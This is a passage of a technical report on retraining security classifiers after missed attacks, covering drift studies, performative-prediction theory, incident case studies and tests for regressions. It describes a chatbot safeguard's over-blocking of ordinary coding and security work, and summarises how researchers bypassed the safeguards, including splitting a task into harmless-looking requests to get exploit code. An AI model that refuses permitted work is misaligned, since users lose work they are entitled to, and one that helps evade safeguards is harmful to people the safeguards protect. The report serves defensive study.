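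Drebin's average F1 fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. Nobody had retrained the detector, so the recovery must have come from a change in the apps. A team that judged it on one bad quarter could have mistaken a passing change for a lasting one.

Monthly retraining prevented much of the decline. Kan and colleagues compared retraining on every new app with retraining on only the apps the detector was least certain about. The labelling times below are based on an estimate they cite, that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

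| New apps labelled each month | Total over four years | Days of labelling | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps achieved nearly half of the possible improvement. Labelling all of them would take one company almost seven years, though automated labels would be faster. Choosing uncertain cases misses any attack that the detector confidently scores as harmless.

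Not every detector loses accuracy this fast. In the same research, a detector of malicious PDFs stayed accurate for ten weeks, though that may be too short to show drift. A detector of Windows malware got worse at the start of 2018, but the people who assembled its data had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect that year, so drift doesn't explain the whole decline.

Studies of network intrusion detectors also support regular updates. Knapińska and Furdek (2025), in *Dynamic ML Model Updating Strategies for Detection of Evolving Network Attacks*, compared fixed detectors with ones they updated after every 250 records. The updated detectors did better in almost every case on three data sets, even though the fixed ones had started with 100 times as much training data. But few operators have correct labels for every batch, as this test did, or data in which attacks make up 20%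 to 40% of the records.

Retraining can also weaken an attack designed against an earlier version of the detector. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) simulated an attacker who knew everything about one day's detector and altered the traffic data to fool it. They retrained the detector daily on a mix of old and new data that included none of the altered traffic. With one method of altering the data, a neural network that had caught essentially all the original attacks caught only 50% of the altered ones. The next day's version caught 90% of them, and the version after that caught 86%.

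This protection depends on the attacker using outdated knowledge. The experiment covered three days of one data set, and the attacker never studied the new versions. elShehaby and Matrawy think retraining would probably not affect attackers who make random changes without studying the detector. Daily retraining probably protects chatbot guards less, because anyone can send a prompt to a public chatbot and see whether it refuses, while outsiders rarely see an intrusion detector's outputs.

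All of this supports retraining on a schedule, with data from many sources. Retraining after each attack requires the same labelling and testing but gives one attacker far more influence over the result. It can also make the classifier more likely to miss an earlier attack that returns. If attackers change methods in response to the last update, that update also influences which attacks appear in the next round of data.

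### When the classifier changes its own future data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models whose decisions affect the data they later train on. They write D(θ) for the data that arrive while a model with weights θ is in use. Each retraining chooses the weights that would have worked best on the data from the previous version:

new weights = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(old weights)

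The model is stable when retraining returns the same weights.

One of their examples, adapted here to fraud labels, shows how this can happen. Suppose reviewers can see the classifier's score for a certain kind of payment, and the score influences their judgement so that the share they label fraudulent is 0.7 + 0.2 · (score − 0.5). If the score starts at 0.5, repeated retraining moves it to 0.70, then 0.74, then 0.748, and it settles at 0.75. This stable score is too high because the classifier's scores influenced the labels used to retrain it.

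Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable point from any starting weights if:

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the weights change by a distance d, the data change by at most ε · d. The change in the data is the smallest average distance that the examples would have to move to turn one data set into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. If the weights or an example move by d, the gradient changes by at most β · d.
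- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which means how sharply it curves upward. At a distance d from any point, the loss is at least (γ/2) · d² above a straight line that touches it at that point.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, less than 1% of the original distance remains after seven rounds. If it is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails.

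Retraining can settle even when the theoretical condition that guarantees it isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score from a logistic regression model. None of the tests met the condition for updating the model one gradient step at a time, but the model still settled when applicants responded only slightly, though not when they responded strongly.

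A strategic attacker can break the sensitivity assumption. Suppose the classifier flags anything that scores above 0.5, and an attack scores 0.49. A tiny change in the weights raises the score to 0.51, so the attacker switches to a completely different method. The data then change far more than the weights did, so the assumption can't hold with a small ε.

The loss can also violate the assumptions, even if attackers respond gradually. Suppose a mail provider flags accounts that send too many messages an hour. It has 200 harmless accounts, ten at each rate from 1 to 20 messages an hour. A spammer has 25 accounts, each of which always sends one message an hour fewer than the limit. At each retraining, the provider chooses the limit that would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest data.

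| Version | Flags accounts that send at least | Spam accounts then send | Harmless accounts flagged | Spam accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

After version 3, catching the 25 spam accounts would mean flagging 30 harmless ones, so the provider goes back to the original limit and the cycle repeats. Each limit is the best for the data used to choose it, but none catches any spam accounts once deployed. The number of mistakes changes in jumps as the limit moves, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. Retraining here only makes the spammer send slightly less, so the provider would do better to keep the first limit and look for some other sign of spam.

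Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that retraining swings between two thresholds forever if some people know the rule exactly and change just enough to pass it, while a random share of people never change. This happens even if the share who never change is tiny. In security, the people who don't adapt are mostly harmless users rather than a random share of everyone, so the result applies only by analogy.

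The theory also assumes a convex loss, which most large classifiers don't have because they are neural networks. It further assumes that deploying the same weights always leads to the same data. But attackers remember earlier versions and share tools, so a classifier that a team restores after six months may face different attacks than it did before.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this last assumption by letting part of the data change for outside reasons. If a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, the condition becomes:

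ε < γ / ((1 − α) · β)

When half of the data don't respond, the other half can be twice as sensitive. But the stable point moves as outside conditions change, so retraining has to keep following it.

This should help security classifiers, because harmless users make up nearly all live traffic and most don't adapt to the classifier. An attack-heavy training set removes much of the benefit. If only attackers adapt, the share of data from users who adapt is 0.01% in the running example's live traffic but 50% in a training set that is half attacks.

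Real people also respond less precisely than these models assume. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya that paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Even participants who knew the app's exact rule varied widely in how they changed their behaviour. This variation makes stable retraining more likely. An attacker who uses software to test thousands of variants is probably closer to the fully informed people in the theory.

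## What happened when deployed detectors were updated after a miss?

In the cases companies have documented, most problems after an update were false alarms. After researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic retrained a classifier that guards its Claude Fable 5 model. The new version blocked that bypass almost every time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Microsoft's mail filters quarantined legitimate messages for a week after a change meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. Neither company published results on older attacks, so these cases offer almost no evidence about whether the updates made the detectors worse at catching them.

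### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that stop it from helping with potentially harmful security tasks. When a classifier flags a request, even by mistake, the user sees a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead.

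False alarms were frequent from the start, as Anthropic had expected. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that a weaker model took over in under 5% of sessions, counting biology and chemistry as well as security.

Security researchers complained within two days. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who wrote that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another researcher, thought the safeguards were reacting to keywords, much like the prompt injection detectors that flagged harmless texts with trigger words. Both commented before any retraining, so the update can't be the only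 cause of later complaints.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on both models on June 12. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after releasing them.

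The miss may not have been dangerous. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only allowed routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but comparing the output with what weaker models can produce is a reasonable way to judge the harm.

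Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating bypasses from 0 to 4. It considers how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other ratings. By the company's account of its tests, the Amazon bypass would rate at or near 0. Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, presumably because it could not sell the model until the government was satisfied, however low the bypass's severity rating.

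### What the July classifier gained and lost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after its suspension. Training probably took much less of that time than investigating the report, testing the replacement and dealing with the government, since building a classifier took less than an hour in the company's earlier experiment with attacks by people.

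Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block a near copy too. Anthropic also says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for variations on the technique, which would have been a better test of what the classifier learned.

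The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that the safeguards are extremely strong, but its summary of their assessment doesn't show how much the retraining improved them.

The updated classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding and fixing known flaws among the benign uses that it doesn't intend to block. But a programmer who asks why a program crashes when it reads a certain file may use nearly the same words and code as somebody looking for a weakness to exploit. Anthropic didn't say what harmless examples, if any, it used to train the classifier to distinguish the two.

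Anthropic also didn't publish the new classifier's false-alarm rate. If users sent a million harmless coding requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would interrupt 1,000 more of them each day, and a rise of two points would interrupt 20,000 more. Anthropic's statement that the classifier flags harmless requests "more often" fits both, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless requests the company was willing to interrupt to close a bypass it considered minor.

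Anthropic also did not publish results on older attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses any that the previous one caught. They can't tell from the company's summary of the government tests either.

Anthropic disclosed the rise in false alarms the day before users got the model back, so it evidently knew about the problem and released the classifier anyway. On June 10, a spokesperson had warned that false alarms might increase while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The spokesperson was talking about a different set of safeguards, which limited the model's help with AI research, but the warning also describes what happened in July.

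### How Anthropic reduced the false alarms

The first large reduction in blocked requests came in biology, on August 7, and was not a response to a missed attack. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower classifier. In the company's tests, the retrained biology classifier sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the biggest difference in everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

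The team achieved that 85% by refining a classifier it had deliberately made too broad, so there were many harmless questions it could stop blocking. A team that has just retrained on an attack has a harder job, because the harmless inputs its classifier now flags are often those most like the attack.

The security classifiers improved on September 1, when Anthropic released an upgraded model, Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* describes this as the average reduction in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, compared with the Fable 5 safeguards.

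Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 instead compares the new safeguards with Fable 5's at launch, before the July update, and reports fewer false alarms. This is consistent with the 60% reduction if that figure is measured from the July classifier and the July update had raised interventions to less than 2.5 times their launch level. But the size of the July increase isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from reversing that increase and how much from other improvements.

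Interventions also include correct blocks, and Anthropic changed which requests should be blocked. Fable 5.1 lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to have only that form. The new rules allow some requests that the old rules prohibited, which lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling hostile requests from harmless ones.

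Anthropic also ran a test that comes closer to measuring the false-alarm rate. It sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. This is better evidence of a real improvement than a count of interventions. However, the language model applied Anthropic's own policy when labeling sessions, so the test can't detect harmless work that the policy wrongly treats as risky.

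The rule change may have reversed part of what the July classifier learned. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say whether they gave it source code, but if they did, some of the behaviour that Anthropic trained its classifier to block in July became acceptable in September. A team in that position has to relabel its stored examples before replaying them.

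The looser rules don't seem to have made the safeguards easier to defeat. Anthropic tested them with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone.

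The testers did better when they split a task into pieces. In ten sessions, they asked for fixes, explanations and small tools that the rules allow, without revealing what they wanted them for. In four of the ten, they eventually obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. More training can't fix this kind of miss, because each request looked like ordinary defensive or educational work.

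Anthropic may have lost some business because of the false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. It's unclear from his remark how much of this was due to the July update and how much to the wide safety margin at launch.

### Microsoft's mail filters

Microsoft had a similar problem on April 22, 2025, when a machine learning model in Exchange Online, its hosted email service, began marking legitimate messages from Adobe as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* says the problem lasted 50 hours and particularly affected messages with links to Adobe's websites. Microsoft believed the model flagged the messages because they resembled spam.

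The day after that incident ended, a model began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft again said that the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Users noticed the problem on April 25, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), and by May 1 Microsoft had returned to an earlier, working version of the model. In the meantime, administrators could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status notices, lists the service as restored at 5:40 on May 2. If that is Japanese time, the incident lasted about six and a half days.

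Reverting to the earlier version fixed the problem, so the newer version very probably caused it. The explanation also matches the broad error that can follow training on attacks. But Microsoft didn't say what it had trained the model on, or whether missed spam had prompted the change. The case is therefore good evidence of how an updated filter can fail, but much weaker evidence about updates made in response to a miss.

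It also shows that an update can cause a serious problem for some users while barely changing the average. Suppose 5% of the legitimate mail an organisation receives comes from Gmail accounts, and an updated filter starts wrongly flagging 2% of that mail. If nothing else changes, the overall false-alarm rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone whose customers all write from Gmail will notice the problem much sooner than someone watching the overall rate.

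An incident in December 2024 affected outgoing mail. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft blamed a recent change to its model for filtering that mail. The notice doesn't explain why Microsoft made the change.

The purpose of the update is clearer in an incident from February 2026. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the notice that closed the incident, attributes it to an updated rule for web addresses that the company had written to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. The rule quarantined legitimate mail for about seven and a half days, from February 5 to February 12. Microsoft didn't name an attack that its filters had missed, but it was evidently trying to keep up with methods they didn't catch well enough.

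This incident involved a detection rule, which shows that an update can make a detector match too broadly even when the model's weights don't change. Like Axelsson's general patterns for intrusions, a rule broad enough to catch new phishing addresses is also more likely to match legitimate ones.

The mistake also affected Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. IT Magazine's *Exchange verschiebt legitime Mails in Quarantäne* reports that people couldn't open links in Teams messages and that administrators received warnings about potentially dangerous clicks. Security staff therefore had to deal with false warnings while their colleagues were missing mail.

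Correcting a mail filter doesn't deliver the messages it has already quarantined. According to a notice from the middle of the incident, preserved by IsDown (2026), the service had stopped quarantining new messages, but Microsoft was still releasing the old ones in stages. An invoice or a job offer may be of little use a week late. Fable 5's users had no such backlog because a weaker model had answered them immediately.

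### The CrowdStrike outage

An update to a detector can crash the computers it protects, not just raise false alarms. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection instructions to Windows computers running its software. The instructions were meant to detect a way attackers' programs communicate with one another, and they changed no model weights. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the new instructions used 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

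Earlier instructions of the same type had accepted any value for the 21st input, so neither testing nor previous releases had exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Testing how many attacks the new instructions caught would not have found this fault, because it was in how the instructions connected to the software that ran them. A retrained classifier can fail in the same way if it expects a feature that the live system doesn't supply.

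### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the incidents with the fullest accounts of what went wrong.

| Case | What was missed | What changed | What broke | How it came to light | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, July 2026 | A bypass found by Amazon researchers | A retrained classifier | More false alarms on harmless coding | Anthropic disclosed it before restoring access | Two months until the next major update to the security safeguards |
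| Exchange Online, April 2025 | Not stated | A machine learning model | Gmail messages marked as spam | Users noticed | About six and a half days |
| Exchange Online, February 2026 | Sophisticated spam and phishing in general | A rule for web addresses | Legitimate mail quarantined and Teams links blocked | Not stated | About seven and a half days |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No particular miss stated | Detection instructions | Windows computers crashed | Computers crashed around the world | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair many computers |

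Microsoft could repair its model in 2025 by restoring the previous version, which was still acceptable. Anthropic could not do the same, because restoring its old classifier would have brought back the bypass that prompted the government's export controls and led to the suspension. A team that retrains under outside pressure may have to accept the new version's false alarms until it can train a better one.

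These cases can't show how often updates go wrong or whether the update process was careful, because companies rarely announce the updates that work. The four Exchange Online incidents described here began between December 2024 and February 2026, a period of about 14 months. Four bad updates would be about 1% of the total if Microsoft changed its filters daily, but more than a quarter if it changed them monthly.

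The record also over-represents failures that people notice. Customers complain within hours when their mail disappears, and users notice when their computers crash. When an update makes a filter forget an old phishing method, users receive a few more dangerous messages, but most won't recognise them, and those who do are unlikely to connect them with a recent update. Forgetting may therefore be more common in deployed detectors than these incidents suggest.

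## Which tests show that the retrained classifier is safe to use?

To show that the retrained classifier is safe to use, a team needs separate test sets for the attack it retrained on, older attacks, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless inputs that resemble the attack. It should also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count those that only the old version classified correctly, because average accuracy can rise even when the classifier stops catching one kind of attack. A team that keeps reusing a test set gradually fits its updates to that set, and small losses that pass the tests at each update can add up to a large one.

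### Four test sets

A validation gate is a set of tests that new weights must pass before they go live. After a missed attack, the gate needs at least four test sets.

| Test set | Contents | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The missed attack | Variants of the attack that are not in the training data | The classifier learned incidental details, such as a file name |
| Older attacks | Examples of every known attack family, with a separate score for each | The classifier has forgotten a family |
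| Ordinary harmless traffic | A recent random sample of what users send | The classifier will raise too many false alarms overall |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless inputs that share words, code or behaviour with the attack | The classifier learned something too broad |

To check whether the classifier learned to recognize the attack method, the team can test it on variants of the attack that were left out of training. The team can also run the recorded attack, but a pass shows only that the training worked as intended.

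*MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which an attacker reuses malware that a detector has forgotten, either unchanged or slightly modified. It counts the forgotten files in each malware family after every monthly update. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few families dominate Android malware for years and that new variants of them keep appearing. The second test set should therefore include altered copies of old attacks as well as the originals.

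The third set needs little labelling. In the running example, one request in 10,000 is hostile, so a random sample of 10,000 contains one attack on average, and nearly everything the classifier flags in it is a false alarm. But such a sample will contain few or no look-alikes. If one request in 50,000 comes from a programmer debugging the kind of flaw the attacker exploited, the sample will probably contain none of these requests. The team has to collect look-alikes deliberately, for example from past false alarms and user complaints.

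### Keeping test data out of training

A classifier can do well on inputs it trained on by memorising them, so the test sets must contain different ones. With synthetic variants, a random split is not enough. If a team generates 50 variants of each of 20 missed requests and randomly sets aside 200 of the 1,000 for testing, each original will have about 40 variants in training and ten in the test. If the variants of one request all keep its odd file name, a classifier that has learned only that name will still catch the ones in the test.

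The team should set aside four of the 20 original requests, with all their variants, for testing. This leaves 200 test examples, none of which shares an original with the training data. If all 20 requests follow one template, this split won't help, and the team needs test attacks from another source, such as a colleague who knows the method but hasn't seen the training examples.

If the team replays old attacks during retraining, it needs other examples from the same families to test for forgetting, because the classifier has already trained on the replayed ones. The team should also choose the threshold on separate data, because a threshold chosen on the test inputs will suit them better than it suits later traffic.

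### Counting what the update broke

Negative flips are the new mistakes that an update introduces. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define their rate for N test inputs as:

negative flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1(old prediction = y and new prediction ≠ y)

Here y is the correct label, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is a mistake that the update corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so an update that raises accuracy by one percentage point may have corrected mistakes on 1% of inputs and introduced none, or corrected mistakes on 6% and introduced new ones on 5%.

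Retraining can cause flips even without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. This may be why Krisiloff's malware model made only 113 new mistakes when extended with extra trees, compared with 246 when fully retrained.

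To judge whether a gain is real, a team can use McNemar's test. Suppose the two versions classify the same 2,000 inputs, and the update corrects 40 and breaks 15. If the update made no real difference, each of these 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

(corrected − broken)² / (corrected + broken) = 25² / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 11.4 or more less than 0.1% of the time, so the gain in accuracy is very probably real.

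The 15 inputs that only the retrained classifier gets wrong might all belong to one old attack family. If the test includes 20 examples of that family and the old version caught them all, detection of the family has fallen from 100% to 25%, even though overall accuracy has risen by 1.25 percentage points, and an attacker who returns to that method will usually get through.

The team should therefore make the same comparison for each family. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all 15 changes would be for the worse only about once in 33,000 times. Smaller drops need more caution because, with 40 families and a 5% chance of a false warning for each, about two will seem to get worse even if none has. McNemar's test assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 40 corrected inputs are variants of one attack, they're closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

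Hostile and harmless inputs need separate flip rates as well. Ghiani and colleagues updated an Android malware detector every three months using only new apps. On average, an update introduced errors on 3.17% of the malware and 0.48% of the harmless apps in the test data from that quarter and earlier ones. Although the malware percentage is higher, at the running example's base rate the same percentages would mean about three newly missed attacks and about 4,800 new false alarms a day.

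A team can find many flips with little labelling, because reviewers need to label only the requests on which the old and new versions disagree. If the classifier has only two possible answers, exactly one version is right on each of those requests. In the running example, the old version flags about 1,080 requests a day and the new one about 3,095, so they disagree on at most about 4,175 of the day's million requests. Reviewers could label a random sample of those.

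Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, use a similar shortcut to choose which images to label for the next round of training. They pick from the images whose predicted class has changed, using a small labelled set to help estimate which new predictions are wrong. They also found that more training data can raise both accuracy and the negative flip rate. In one experiment with 15 kinds of image, the flip rate fell as they added balanced data but rose as they added data in which some kinds were much rarer than others. Attack data are usually far from balanced, so a team shouldn't assume that flips will become rarer as accuracy improves.

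### How many inputs the tests need

A classifier that catches every attack in a small test may still miss many others. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest plausible miss rate, roughly 3/n.

| Attacks tested, with none missed | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
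| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a 1% limit on the miss rate takes about 300 test attacks if the classifier catches them all, and about 470 if it misses one. Few teams will have 300 independent examples of an old attack family, so the test for forgetting can usually reveal only large losses. These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Someone who searches for a weakness will find one more often than a random sample suggests.

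Tests for false alarms need many inputs because the rates are low. On 10,000 harmless inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 10 alarms and 0.3% gives about 30. The first count will usually fall between about 4 and 17 and the second between about 20 and 41, so the test can distinguish the two rates. On 1,000 inputs, the expected counts are 1 and 3, and chance could easily reverse their order.

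Smaller rises can still matter, since an increase from 0.10% to 0.12% would add about 200 false alarms a day in the running example, but only about two in a test of 10,000 inputs. Running both versions on the same inputs also makes small rises easier to detect. Suppose the old version flags 100 of 100,000 harmless inputs and the new one flags 120. If each version classified a separate sample, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If both classified the same sample, and both flagged 95 of the same inputs, the update corrected 5 false alarms and added 25. McNemar's statistic is then 20² / 30, or 13.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than once in 1,000 times.

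### Attacks that work only on the new version

Most attacks in a test set were tried against an earlier version of the classifier, but an attacker will look for changes that fool the new one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) shows that updating an image classifier can improve both its accuracy and its average resistance to altered images while making some images easier to attack.

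An image is a robustness negative flip if a search for a small alteration that causes a misclassification fails against the old version of the classifier but succeeds against the new one. Researchers run a separate search against each version, with a fixed limit on how far any pixel can change. Very few of these images were also ordinary negative flips, which the old version classifies correctly and the new version misclassifies without any alteration. A test that used only unaltered images would therefore have missed nearly all the robustness negative flips.

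A security team can do something similar with an automated attacker. The team would start from the same set of hostile requests, allow the same number of attempts against each version, and record which requests eventually get past each one. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 resisted its automated attacker about as well as Fable 5, but two versions with the same average success rate can fail on different requests. The comparison is also less exact for text than for images, because there is no obvious limit on how far an attacker can reword a request. Even if the automated attacker fails on a request, another wording might still get past the classifier.

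As a remedy, Angioni and colleagues also propose training the new version on altered images and penalising it for departing from the old version's outputs where the old version withstood the alterations. They report fewer flips of both kinds than with competing methods, but they tested only image classifiers.

### Training methods that reduce negative flips

A team that finds too many negative flips can retrain with a method designed to reduce them. Positive-congruent training, from Yan and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For each training example, the penalty is:

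λ · (α + β · c) · ½ · (new output − old output)²

The outputs are the raw scores that the classifier converts to probabilities. With several classes, the penalty adds up the squared differences across them. The value of c is 1 if the old version classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't, while λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. Unlike in ordinary distillation, a positive β makes the new version copy the old one more closely where the old one was right. The penalty has no effect on a missed attack when α is zero, but a higher α pulls the new version's score for that attack back towards the old version's incorrect one.

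Yan and colleagues retrained an image classifier on the same data with and without this penalty. The penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed (30.3% without the penalty and 30.5% with it). Averaging the outputs of many models cut the flip rate to 1.70%, but the combined model had about 16 times as many parameters. Giving more weight to examples the old version got right reduced flips slightly on one collection of images but increased them on another.

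Ghiani and colleagues tested the penalty on Android malware detectors, with less consistent results. Each update in the table used new apps alone, new apps with the penalty, or all old and new apps together.

| Apps and detector | Training | Malware newly missed per update | Harmless apps newly flagged per update | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, small neural network | New apps | 3.17% | 0.48% | 84.0% |
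| | New apps with penalty | 1.05% | 0.13% | 83.7% |
| | All apps | 1.16% | 0.23% | 87.1% |
| 2014–2018, small neural network | New apps | 2.92% | 0.27% | 84.9% |
| | New apps with penalty | 1.75% | 0.08% | 81.3% |
| | All apps | 0.54% | 0.07% | 92.3% |
| 2017–2019, deeper neural network | New apps | 7.08% | 1.84% | 76.3% |
| | New apps with penalty | 3.35% | 0.20% | 63.9% |
| | All apps | 2.91% | 1.05% | 85.2% |

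The penalty reduced both kinds of flip in every test, but it made the deeper network catch 12 percentage points less malware. On current and future quarters of the 2014–2018 apps, the share of malware the small network caught also fell, from 70.8% to 61.9%. That makes the penalty a poor choice for a team that is retraining because its classifier missed something new. One reason for the lower detection rates may be that Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, which pulled missed malware towards its old scores two-thirds as strongly as it pulled correctly classified apps. Training on all the data caught the most malware in all three tests, and the penalty did slightly better on newly missed malware in only one of them.

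A low flip rate doesn't prove that an update is good, because, as Yan and colleagues point out, a copy of the old classifier would have a flip rate of zero. A release check should measure both the flip rate and how well the retrained classifier detects the attack that the old one missed.

Krisiloff instead gave less weight in training to files that the original malware model had misclassified. This reduced new mistakes from 0.12% to 0.09% of the test files and raised accuracy from 99.33% to 99.38%. Krisiloff suspects that the model improved because some of those files had wrong labels. After a real miss, however, this method would give less weight to the attack that the team most wants the classifier to learn.

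Weight interpolation changes the classifier after training instead. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tune the old version on old and new data together, then average each weight with its old value:

final weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · new weights

In this formula, α is the share that comes from the old version. Keeping part of the old version can help, as it does for the network detector that forgot a slow scan while learning a flood attack. Training on the flood alone raised its second weight from −1 to 1.05. With α at 0.3, that weight becomes about 0.44. The slow scan then scores 0.64 and the flood 0.61, so the detector catches both.

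Schumann and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that sort news articles and requests to virtual assistants. It reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the accuracy gained from the new data. In all but one experiment, some value of α above zero reduced flips while matching the accuracy of a model newly fine-tuned on all the data. The team can try several values without retraining, and the final classifier needs no more compute to run. But the team should choose α on data outside the gate, because picking the value that does best on the gate's test inputs would fit the classifier to them. The result may not carry over to attacks, since these classifiers faced no adversaries.

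Another method is for classifiers that gain new categories, such as an intrusion detector that names the type of attack. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) add a fixed bonus to the raw scores of the new categories during training and remove it afterwards. The correct old category has to outscore the new ones despite their bonus, so the model learns to separate the old categories by a wider margin. This could make the model less accurate on the new categories, so the researchers also train it to match correct predictions from both the old model and a separate new model.

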